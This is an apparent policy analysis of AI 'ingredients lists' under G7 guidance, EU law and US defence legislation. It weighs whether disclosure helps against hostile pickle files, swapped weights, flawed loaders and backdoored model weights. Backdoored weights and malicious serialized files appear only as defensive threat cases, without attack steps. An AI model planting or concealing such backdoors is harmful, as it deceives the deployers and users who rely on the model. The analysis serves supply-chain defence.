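Three specialists welcomed the G7 guidance in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, but they assessed it differently. Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats said that it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and provides a baseline where none existed. Allan Friedman, who co-wrote the think tank's list, said that the elements are potential rather than minimum ones, since nobody has to supply them. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried about how easily organisations could apply the guidance. Raidman and Bardenstein have both built tools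 that generate AI ingredients lists, so they have a commercial interest in their adoption, and Friedman was about to publish a competing proposal.

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson object that some elements, particularly "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are too open-ended for different companies to complete in the same way. The criticism of "security controls" is fair, because the examples range from encryption to physical security and staff procedures, with no indication of where a supplier should stop. "Model input-output properties" seems easier to defend, because a customer can check what type of data a model accepts and how much text it can handle.

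Other elements are harder to measure than either of these. For datasets, the agencies suggest statistics such as the mean, median and skewness where relevant, but these have no obvious meaning for a collection of web pages. For security, they suggest measuring robustness but don't name a test, so two suppliers' scores might not be comparable. Uptime and incident resolution time are measurable, but they describe how well a company runs a service, and they change from month to month. A file format, such as "safetensors" or "pickle", would be easier to state and check.

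Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the G7 agencies for having government experts agree the list among themselves, whereas NTIA developed its original elements for software in an open process with industry, security researchers and open-source developers. Wider consultation might have produced a shorter list with clearer definitions. It might still have omitted the file format, which Friedman and Leiserson also left out of their own proposal.

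Raidman mainly complained that the guidance does not adequately cover what happens while a system is running. The G7 list asks how data flows between a system's parts and which outside services it uses, but this describes the system's design. Friedman and Leiserson accept that their list has the same limit, because AI systems increasingly call on outside tools and data as they work. Loading code can raise this problem even in a simple product, if the product downloads the latest `modeling_tern.py` each time it starts.

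The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. It wants organisations to connect inventories to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Organisations can already do this for the loading libraries, but much less for weights, because a published hash identifies only exact copies of a bad model. A company that bans pickle could have its software automatically reject any product whose inventory lists a pickle file, but only if suppliers recorded the format in a field the software could read.

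## Which laws and bills require disclosure, and do they reach weights?

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a software bill of materials (SBOM) for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. In the United States, Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write security rules that cover model weights, and one representative has proposed a compulsory AI bill of materials for defence contractors. None of these measures mentions the file format of a model's weights, and it is unsettled whether the EU's SBOM requirement covers weights.

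### The SBOM duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, including any company that sells software under its own name. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to *AI in every product* by the law firm CMS.

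Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to document their products' components, including by drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components a product uses directly, so it could leave out the library that opens the model files. For example, if a product uses Flair directly, and PyTorch only because Flair needs it, the SBOM could list Flair but omit PyTorch. Readers could not then tell from the SBOM whether the product has a version of PyTorch with a flawed restricted loader.

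The Act does not list the fields an SBOM must contain, so it does not require a hash or a model's lineage. The Commission can specify the format and contents later. European standards bodies are also writing standards to support the Act. The standard on vulnerability handling is expected on 31 October 2026, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, part of an unofficial guide at cyberresilienceact.eu. Either the Commission's specification or a standard could add fields for models without a change in the law.

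Customers have no right to see the SBOM. The manufacturer keeps it with its technical documentation, and the national authority that enforces the Act can demand it if needed to check compliance. Authorities can also collect SBOMs to study how heavily the EU depends on particular components. A manufacturer that chooses to share its SBOM with users must tell them where to find it. So the firm with 300 applications would still have to negotiate with each supplier for the SBOMs it wants to search.

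### Reporting since September 2026

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and manufacturers must also inform affected users.

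According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, this duty also covers products already on the market and flaws in other companies' components. If attackers used CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that bypassed `trust_remote_code`, against a product that includes Transformers, the product's manufacturer would have to report it, even though Hugging Face wrote the faulty code.

An exploited backdoor in a model's weights may qualify too. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product, without requiring the weakness to be in its code. A manufacturer might therefore have to report an attack through a backdoor in `tern-7b` even if it never had to list the model. Such reports will probably be rare, because the duty begins only when the manufacturer learns of the attack, and backdoors are hard to detect.

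### Is a weights file computer code?

The Act defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code" (European Union, 2024). Whether the Act covers a weights file sold on its own depends on what counts as computer code.

The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defines computer code as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which programmers write and a computer compiles or interprets. Both consist of instructions, and `model.safetensors` contains none. On this reading, a company that sold only that file would not be selling software.

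The pickle copy is more plausibly software because `pytorch_model.bin` includes instructions for the pickle machine. SavedModel and ONNX files might also count as software because they contain graphs of operations, as might GGUF files that contain a chat template.

The Act could therefore cover a model in one format but not in another. This would make some sense for malicious code, which only the pickle file can run, but not for backdoors in the weights, which would be the same in both files.

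A court could read "computer code" broadly enough to include weights, because weights determine what a program does and the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to make whole products secure. But the Act doesn't mention weights, while the EU AI Act, adopted a few months earlier, does. The narrow reading therefore seems more likely for a safetensors file. The Commission's guidance does not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

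The Commission approved the final guidance on 27 July 2026. The unofficial guide reports that the final version still treats software as covering machine code and source code. Its summary does not mention weights, and neither do those by Lewis Silkin, the law firm Orrick and the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Commission may publish further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, which would be a natural place to address weights.

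The European Commission's staff also maintain a less formal document, *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). Its January 2026 version gives apps, firmware, printer drivers and operating systems as examples of software, but not AI models.

### Weights inside a product

Most customers get a model as part of a larger product. Suppose a company sells a desktop program that uses `tern-7b` to summarise documents. The program is software, so the Act applies to the company. The SBOM has to cover the program's components, and the Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. Whether the weights are a component therefore depends again on whether they count as "computer code". On the narrow reading, the company would list Transformers and might list `modeling_tern.py`, but could leave out `model.safetensors`.

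The Act's other duties would still apply to how the program uses the model. From December 2027, the company must assess the security risks of the whole product, ship it with secure default settings, and exercise due diligence when it uses other organisations' components. Under these rules, the company would struggle to defend a program that downloaded pickle files from a model hub and loaded them without restrictions. An authority could ask for the risk assessment and might learn from it how the program loads the model, but the customer would not see that document either.

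CMS expects the SBOM duty to mean "in practice presumably an ML-BOM as well", but does not explain how weights meet the Act's definition of software. A manufacturer may still list the weights, since an SBOM that leaves out the model would be of little use for managing the model's risks.

CMS also considers it largely irrelevant whether a company uses an open model or a commercial service. This is right about who counts as the manufacturer, but the choice affects what the product contains. According to the Commission's FAQs, a cloud service that another company designed and runs under its own responsibility is not itself a product with digital elements. A program that sends text to such a service contains no weights to list.

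These rules would apply to `tern-7b` as follows from December 2027:

| What a company does | Does the Act apply? | Must an SBOM list the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells only `model.safetensors` | Probably not, on the narrow reading | No, if the Act does not apply |
| Sells the whole folder, including the script | Probably, because the script is source code | Unsettled |
| Sells a desktop program that contains the model | Yes | Unsettled |
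| Sells a phone app that needs the model on the company's own servers | Yes, and the server software can count as part of the product | Unsettled |
| Offers the model only through a website | Generally not | No |

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product takes on a manufacturer's duties, and CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification. The Commission's test, as Lewis Silkin describes it, is whether a change alters the product's purpose or its security risks. Training a model to operate other programs could alter both, while further training on a few hundred examples of a company's house style might not alter either.

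### Open-source models

The Act generally does not apply to free software that nobody supplies commercially. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, gives the software away to make money from other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Volunteers who publish `tern-7b` on Hugging Face would have no SBOM duty. A company that published the same files to sell a service built on them might have that duty, if the files count as software.

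A model with a free licence and public weights could fail the Act's definition of open-source software. The definition requires openly shared source code as well as a licence that lets people use, modify and share the software, and many developers keep a model's nearest equivalents to source code private. The Act would still not apply to the model's makers if they had no commercial activity.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support free software intended for commercial use without selling it themselves. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with authorities, but do not have to produce an SBOM. The PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts safetensors, may be a steward.

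A company that builds free software into a paid product must do due diligence on it, although Orrick notes that the company does not become responsible for the component's own compliance. For an open model, this means the company has to find out where the model came from, but the volunteers who made it have no matching duty to provide that information.

### What the AI Act requires developers to document

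The EU AI Act requires three sets of technical information that could help identify a model. Annex IV applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Annexes XI and XII apply to general-purpose models.

| | Annex IV | Annex XI | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | The provider of the high-risk system | The provider of the model | The provider of the model |
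| Who can get it | National authorities and the bodies that assess the system | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
| Software versions | Versions of relevant software and firmware | No specific item | Versions of relevant software for using the model, where applicable |
| Dependencies | How software components work together | Tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model | The same, and how the model interacts with other software |
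| Provenance | Origin of the training data, and use of other organisations' pre-trained systems | Type and origin of the training data | Type and origin of the training data |
| File format of the weights | No item | No item | No item |

In Annexes XI and XII, "format" refers to a model's inputs and outputs, such as text or images, rather than its files. Annex XII comes closest to requiring disclosure of loading code, because a company that receives `tern-7b` should be told which versions of Transformers and PyTorch it needs. A developer could mention `modeling_tern.py` among the tools for integrating the model, but the annex does not specifically ask for scripts or the `trust_remote_code` setting.

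The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, is more specific. Its documentation form has entries for the software needed to use a model, including versions, and for any general-purpose models from which the developer adapted it. It also asks for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the files, where available. These entries would record much of what a customer needs to trace a model, but the form has no entry for the format of the weights.

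The code also has a safety and security chapter for developers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The chapter requires them to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

### Models that escape the documentation duties

The rules don't cover every model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If `tern-7b` had seven billion weights and its makers trained it on three trillion tokens, its training would have taken 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^23, calculations, which is just over the threshold. With two trillion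 tokens, the model would fall just under it.

Companies that fine-tune a model usually have no such duty. The same guidelines suggest treating them as providers only if their training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For `tern-7b`, that would mean training on about one trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The AI Act therefore seldom requires people who adapt a model to record which model they started from, unless the adapted model becomes part of a high-risk system.

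Open-source models are mostly exempt as well. Developers do not have to supply the information in Annexes XI and XII if they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The two EU laws also have different criteria for exemptions. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, explains that exemption from the Cyber Resilience Act depends on commercial activity, while exemption from the AI Act depends mainly on the licence and what the developer publishes. A developer could therefore be exempt from one law and subject to the other. A company selling a product that contains an open model cannot assume that the model's makers have produced any documentation for either law.

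### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, delaying the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Annex IV. For uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the changes ease the pressure on businesses but advises them to keep preparing, because classifying a system can be complicated.

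### The 2026 US defence act

US defence law refers to model files more directly than EU law does. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, ordered the Defense Department to write a security policy for its AI systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the policy to address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", the kind that hides code in a pickle file. The policy was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress on the department's AI security by 31 August. Section 1512 applies to the department and does not require suppliers to disclose anything.

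U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) could lead to duties for suppliers. It requires the Department of Defense to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it, by amending its procurement rules or by similar means. The framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Its definition of AI technology expressly includes model weights, source code and training data, so weights are covered whether or not they count as software.

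The framework must address supply-chain risks and tampering, but section 1513 does not mention a bill of materials, file formats or lineage. The department could add such requirements. It must weigh the costs, including any slowdown in AI development, and draw on existing security standards as far as it can.

Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a progress update to its defence committees by 16 June 2026, and section 1513 does not require the department to publish the update. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes what Congress ordered but reports no completed work. It was written in April, before the update was due, so it is poor evidence of how far the department has got. Contractors have no duty under section 1513 until the department changes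 its contract rules.

Another part of the 2026 act gives contractors a reason to know a model's origin. Section 1532 bars the department from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service. A contractor using a fine-tuned model with no recorded lineage might not know that it descended from a DeepSeek model, and would then be unable to judge whether the ban might apply.

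### The withdrawn federal attestation

Outside defence, the US government has reduced what it requires of software suppliers. A 2022 purchasing policy required agencies to obtain a statement from each supplier, usually on a common form, that it followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that policy in January 2026. Agencies may still use the form, but they now choose their own approach according to risk.

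Little changed directly for model files, because the common form had no list of components and no questions about weights. But the form gave the government one set of terms for all suppliers, and the government could have added questions about models to it. Each agency now has to decide for itself whether to ask such questions, and suppliers may face different ones from each agency.

### Bynum's proposed bill of materials

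The most detailed US proposal came in June 2026 from Janelle Bynum, a Democratic representative from Oregon. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first supplies an AI bill of materials. The contractor would also have to provide an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

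The amendment lists eleven items for each model. For a product that contains `tern-7b`, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `tern-7b` |
| Identifiers | Its package URL |
| Version or release | The commit |
| Supplier | The company that provided the copy |
| Origin | Tern, which made the model |
| Lineage | `tern-7b-base` |
| Licence | The terms of use |
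| Integrity reference | The hash of the weights |
| Self-hosted or custom models | The container or virtual machine in which the model runs |
| Source registries and their versions | Hugging Face |
| AI agents and their limits | What an agent using the model may read, write or execute |

The amendment's first eight items match eight of the nine elements in Friedman and Leiserson's proposal from the same month, which suggests a common source. Neither list includes file format. The amendment would require contractors to give "file paths" for components, and a path ending in `model.safetensors` would make the format fairly clear. But Bynum put that requirement in the section on data, so a contractor might apply it only to datasets.

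The amendment covers loading code better than the EU laws do. Contractors would list machine-learning frameworks, third-party packages and the software needed to run a model, including indirect dependencies. For the product that uses PyTorch only through Flair, the contractor would therefore have to list both. Contractors would also describe the configurations in use, and a careful contractor could record there that `trust_remote_code` is on. The amendment does not mention downloads at start-up or scripts that come with a model.

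The amendment would be hard to comply with because it is so broad. It would apply to all goods and services that use AI, with no exception for minor uses such as a spam filter. Contractors would have to describe training data, hardware, access permissions, and who changed each component and why. A contractor that buys access to a closed commercial model could not know much of this, and the amendment does not specify whether "undisclosed by the developer" would be an acceptable answer.

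Bynum offered the text as an amendment to the House's 2027 defence bill. The House Rules Committee drew up a rule limiting the House to amendments on the committee's list. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 to 206. A MeriTalk article, from a government technology news site, describes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in the bill but mentions no AI bill of materials. This is weak evidence that the House left Bynum's amendment out, because the article covers only some of the bill's provisions.

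The Senate had not begun debating its own version when the House voted, because an attempt to start debate had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, so negotiators could drop or add such a requirement. Bynum's text creates a duty only if it becomes part of the final act.

### Which duties bind suppliers now

As of December 2026, the main EU duties already in force are these:

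| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products covered by the Act | National response teams, ENISA and affected users | Any inventory, and any problem that attackers have not yet exploited |
| Annex XI of the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | File format, hashes and custom scripts |
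| Annex XII of the AI Act | The same developers | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | File format, hashes and custom scripts |

The United States has no general federal duty to supply an SBOM, though an agency can require one by contract. Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply to sell a new one. That duty covers software components, so, as with the Cyber Resilience Act, it is unclear whether it covers weights.

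A company that buys a finished product with `tern-7b` inside therefore gets very little information from these laws. The model's developer may have to inform the product's manufacturer about software versions, but the manufacturer does not have to pass that information on. The manufacturer must write an SBOM from December 2027 but can keep it private. The buyer has to ask in the contract for the facts it needs, including which weights file the product loads, which model those weights descend from and whether `modeling_tern.py` runs.

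## Would mandatory disclosure reduce the risk?

Mandatory disclosure would probably help customers find products that contain a flawed loading library or a model already known to be bad. It would do much less to stop people from making and spreading hostile files. Its value also depends on suppliers keeping accurate records and customers using them, and experience with ordinary SBOMs is discouraging on both points.

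### How accurate ordinary SBOMs are

Most suppliers generate SBOMs with software tools, and the tools often disagree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six of these tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs. Average agreement between two tools on which packages a project contains was 7.8% for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java. Part of the disagreement comes from the formats, since SPDX lists the project itself among its packages and CycloneDX does not. But even the old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only about half of the packages.

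A customer checking a product for a flawed library needs the library's version number. For Python, the language of most model-loading code, one tool gave a version for every package it listed, while Syft gave one for 43% and ScanCode for 31%. If an SBOM lists PyTorch without a version, the customer can't tell whether the product has the fixed release.

Two tools also recorded different hashes for a file named `Rakefile` in the same project, although they used the same hashing method. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of a common rule for naming files and of clear instructions for reproducing the hashes. Many thousands of model repositories contain a file named `model.safetensors`, so a rule that required hashes of weights would have to specify how suppliers identify the file, including its folder and commit.

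In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such disagreements in 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. The tool cdxgen found at least 98.7% of the dependencies in both languages. Syft found all of them in Rust but only 43.8% in JavaScript, and Trivy found 83.9% in Rust and 32.7% in JavaScript.

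Most of the differences came from deliberate choices, such as which kinds of dependency to count, so a low score doesn't always mean a tool made an error. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, though, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. CycloneDX requires only the name and version of the format, so an empty list can still be a valid file. Two suppliers with identical software could hand over very different lists, and Prado and colleagues warn that a supplier could break the law through its choice of tool without anyone noticing.

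An SBOM that falls short of an official minimum can still be useful. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, using 10,000 popular projects in ten languages. None fully met NTIA's 2021 minimum, because they lacked supplier names. Yet in nearly every language, GitHub's SBOMs produced more matches to known vulnerabilities than the other tools' SBOMs did. More matches are not necessarily better, since some may be false. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application.

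Early results for models look similar. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that AI bills of materials generated for Hugging Face models had every required field, but that information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often weak or missing. Wang and colleagues use the term "illusion of completeness" for the same pattern in ordinary SBOMs, where a record passes the formal check but lacks facts that people need.

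### What SBOMs cost

US agencies have made a planning estimate of the time an SBOM requirement would take. In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), a proposed rule for federal contractors, they assumed that each contractor would spend 80 hours a year developing and maintaining an SBOM, whether it sold one small program or hundreds of products. For 70,526 contractors, about two-thirds of them small businesses, that came to 5.6 million hours, more than half of the proposal's total paperwork hours.

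SBOMs can also save work. Japan's economy ministry, METI, reports a pilot from the 2022 financial year on medical-device software with about 80 components. An SBOM tool cut the work of tracking vulnerabilities to about 30% of what it took by hand. This figure comes from a single pilot and excludes the price of the tool and the work of fixing flaws.

In *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (2025), half of the participating manufacturers expected the Act as a whole to raise their costs by less than 20%, a quarter expected a rise of 20 to 40%, and a quarter expected no increase.

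None of these figures includes models. A supplier that already produces SBOMs could add a model's format and hash with very little work, because software can generate both. Reconstructing an unrecorded lineage could take weeks and would sometimes be impossible.

### Whether buyers use them

In *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) found that nine companies with advanced programmes for supply-chain security made little use of their suppliers' SBOMs. They interviewed 61 people at the companies in 2022 and 2023. Each company got a score from 0 to 1 for each task, with 0.25 for an early trial. The average was 0.19 for delivering SBOMs, 0.08 for delivering provenance records and 0.03 for using SBOMs. The nine companies would average 0.03 if one had begun a trial and the other eight had done nothing.

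Production has since grown faster than use. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025 and found that 78% had begun to adopt SBOMs. But 39% never received an SBOM with the off-the-shelf software they bought, and another 39% rarely did. Only 10% required SBOMs in their supplier contracts, and only 7% reported no gap between generating SBOMs and using them. About two-thirds of the respondents were large organisations and more than 80% were companies directly affected by the Cyber Resilience Act, so the average firm is probably further behind.

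The same survey suggests that a law can get people to write SBOMs. In it, 43% of respondents said the Act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools, almost two years before the duty begins. It is less clear that a law gets anyone to act on them. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) analysed 620 SBOMs that open-source projects had published for a purpose such as managing vulnerabilities or licences, and found that they still listed components with serious, unrepaired flaws. Some of those flaws may have been harmless in context, but publishing the lists had not led the projects to remove them.

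These studies measure the quality of SBOMs and the practices of organisations. They don't compare how often firms with and without SBOMs are attacked, so the case for a disclosure rule for models has to rest partly on reasoning about its likely effects.

### Five cases

A law could require anyone who sells a product containing a model to give customers a machine-readable record. The record would list the format of every model file the product can load, the producer and hash of the weights, and any earlier models the weights came from. It would also list the loading libraries with their versions, any scripts with their exact revisions, and safety settings such as `trust_remote_code`.

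**A stranger uploads a hostile pickle file** labelled as a copy of `tern-7b`. The uploader sells nothing and would ignore the rule anyway, so a developer who downloads the file and opens it without a restricted loader still runs the attacker's code. The rule matters only if a vendor builds the file into a product. The vendor would then have to declare a pickle file from an unfamiliar account, and a customer that refuses pickle could reject the product automatically. But by then the vendor has probably opened the file on its own computers during testing.

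**An attacker swaps a trusted publisher's file.** The attacker takes over the account of Tern, the model's maker, and replaces `model.safetensors`. A vendor downloads the new file, calculates its hash and enters it in the record. The record is accurate but gives no warning. A customer might notice the change by comparing this record with the one for the vendor's previous release, which would show a different hash for the same version of the model, but few customers are likely to do this by hand. Once Tern discovers the intrusion and publishes the bad file's hash, any customer with a complete set of records can find the affected products in minutes.

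**Researchers find a flaw in a loading library.** As with Log4j, an ordinary SBOM is enough to identify the affected applications if it includes indirect dependencies. The extra fields would help customers decide what to repair first. For example, CVE-2025-32434 affects PyTorch's restricted loader up to version 2.5.1. If 60 of the firm's 300 applications include an affected version, but the records show that 45 of these load only safetensors files, the firm can start with the other 15. Disclosure gives no protection before the flaw becomes public.

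**A safetensors file holds backdoored weights.** The record could correctly list a safe format, current libraries and a matching hash, and a customer might find that reassuring. As in the earlier search for `tern-7b`, the hash and the lineage help only after someone discovers the backdoor. If suppliers had entered "undisclosed" for lineage, the customer would find only exact copies of the file.

**A vendor ships an outdated loader.** Suppose a new product loads a pickle file with PyTorch 2.4, in which the restricted loader is off by default. The record would show the old version, the pickle file and the setting before the customer installs anything. The customer could demand an update or buy from someone else. Friedman and Leiserson make the general economic argument that suppliers have a reason to use better components when buyers can see what is in a product.

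Even so, the record may omit the loader. *Software Dark Matter* notes that many popular software images contain manually installed programs that common SBOM generators overlook. A vendor that had copied an old loader into its own code by hand could unintentionally generate a list that shows no problem.

The rule would help most in the two cases about ordinary libraries, where a complete SBOM already provides much of the needed information. The most useful additions there would state which model files the product loads and with which settings. Current standards have no dedicated fields for these facts.

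### Objections and replies

Anyone willing to upload malware will also falsely label it as safetensors. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports that attackers can also write a project's files so that SBOM tools misread them, causing an honest supplier to pass on a false list. A disclosure rule is therefore weak against malice but works better against carelessness, because vendors have customers, contracts and reputations to protect. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and the laws against false claims already cover a supplier that misstates what it sells, provided the requirement is clear.

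A second complaint is that declaring a file's format is unnecessary because software can detect it. This is true when the customer has the files, and it is a good reason not to expect much from a format field alone. But a customer choosing between products usually doesn't have the files yet, and some products download their model only at start-up. Inspecting a folder also shows only which files are there. Finding out which ones the product opens, and whether the restricted loader is on, requires a declaration or a test of the running product.

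Disclosing a model's lineage could reveal trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would have suppliers record openly that the information is missing. A law-firm article on Mondaq suggests sharing more than that, by depositing the information with a third party, having an independent reviewer check it, or disclosing it in stages under stricter confidentiality. Naming the base model also reveals much less than describing the training data. Still, if "undisclosed" is always an acceptable answer, many suppliers will give it, and customers won't be able to trace a backdoor through those models.

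Volunteers have the strongest case for an exemption. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* found policy-driven SBOMs in only 0.56% of the repositories it examined. Few open-source projects, therefore, do this work unprompted. A rule that made hobbyists spend 80 hours a year on records would lead some of them to stop publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act already exempts non-commercial developers, and a rule for models could do the same. The vendor that profits from the model would then have to find out what it can and mark the rest as unknown.

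Records also go out of date, sometimes within a day. If a product fetches the newest `modeling_tern.py` each time it starts, the record may describe a script the product no longer runs. At the end of 2025, 52% of ENISA's respondents had at least partly automated SBOM updates over a product's support period. For scripts, the better remedy is to require vendors to pin the revision they ship, so that the record stays correct until the next release.

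Most of the record would be irrelevant to customers of hosted models. They send text to a provider's servers and never load a file, so a hostile pickle endangers the provider's machines first. It can also endanger the customers' data, but they can't repair the provider's loader. They would benefit from knowing the exact version of the model that answers them and from being warned before it changes. The article on Mondaq gives the example of an inspection system on a production line that starts missing defects after the vendor updates its model. Without a record of what changed, the manufacturer can't tell whether it is dealing with ordinary deterioration or an attack.

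Finally, an inventory could help attackers choose a target. An attacker who sees PyTorch 2.5.1 and a pickle file listed knows which exploit to prepare. This hardly mattered with Log4Shell, since attackers tried every server they could reach. It matters somewhat more for models, because an attacker usually has to get a victim to load a file and can't easily see from outside which loader the victim has. Sharing records with customers under confidentiality terms would reduce this risk but not remove it, because any large vendor's list would reach hundreds of firms. Defenders need the same information to repair the product, and they currently lack it more often than a determined attacker does.

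### Alternatives to disclosure

Several other measures act before an attack succeeds, whereas disclosure mostly helps people respond. The table compares them on the five cases.

| Measure | Hostile upload | Swapped file | Flaw in a loading library | Backdoored weights | Outdated loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Helps only if a vendor ships the file | Helps find copies afterwards | Finds affected products | Helps find copies and descendants afterwards | Shows the version before purchase |
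| Ban on pickle in procurement | Keeps it out of purchased products | Stops hostile pickle, not altered weights | Avoids flaws in pickle loading | No effect | Avoids the pickle risk |
| Safe defaults | Block most hostile code | Block most hostile code, not altered weights | No help if the flaw is in the default | No effect | Missing from old versions |
| Checks by hubs | Catch many files | Catch recognisable malware | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
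| Compulsory signing | Helps if users accept only known signers | Reveals the swap | No effect | No effect if the maker signed the file | No effect |
| Isolated loading | Limits the damage | Limits the damage from code | Limits the damage | No effect on the model's answers | Limits the damage |

A ban on pickle is the simplest measure for a large buyer to adopt, because it can put one sentence in its contracts and check compliance by inspecting the delivered files. The ban would burden developers who use pickle for more than weights, for example to pause a training run. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that safetensors greatly limits what they can save in a model file. A sensible ban would therefore cover finished products and exempt research. It would also need to cover scripts and configuration files, or attackers could use those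 instead.

Buyers could not rely on pickle disappearing by itself. Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025, although newer repositories use the format less. They expected pickle models to remain a risk for the next few years.

Safe defaults protect people who have never heard of the problem. When PyTorch turned its restricted loader on by default, everyone who updated benefited without doing any paperwork, except users of libraries such as Flair that turn it off again. This change probably did more against hostile uploads than any disclosure rule could. It doesn't protect software that nobody updates, but an inventory is a good way to find that software.

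Hubs are well placed to catch hostile uploads because they receive each file before anyone downloads it. As described earlier, their scanners miss some hostile files and flag some safe ones, so hubs would do better to combine scanning with stricter rules. A hub could hide pickle files by default when the same repository offers safetensors. Such rules would not help a company that gets its models directly from a supplier.

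Compulsory signing is the best answer to a swapped file, but a law that required signatures without verification would mostly produce more `model.sig` files.

Isolated loading limits the damage from hostile files that get through other defences. The user opens the model in a virtual machine or container that has no passwords, private documents or internet access. If the file runs an attacker's code, the code has little to steal and no easy way to send it anywhere. This works even against flaws that nobody has reported, although a flaw in the isolation itself could let the code escape.

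Isolation does little about a backdoor in the weights, because a useful product eventually has to give the model real data and act on its answers. It also takes engineering work that a small firm may not be able to do well.

Safe defaults, signed files and isolated loading would protect a buyer more than a full description of a product that lacks them. But the buyer can't see from outside which of these protections the vendor uses, so a short declaration of them might be more useful than several of the descriptive fields in current proposals, such as a model's intended uses.

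### Requiring suppliers to know their components first

Friedman and Leiserson think governments can start before anyone agrees on a list of fields. Under their proposal, governments would first require suppliers to know what is in their AI products, answer questions about possible risks, and keep track of what they don't know. Suppliers could store the information in any system, such as an SBOM or an internal database, and would not have to hand it over.

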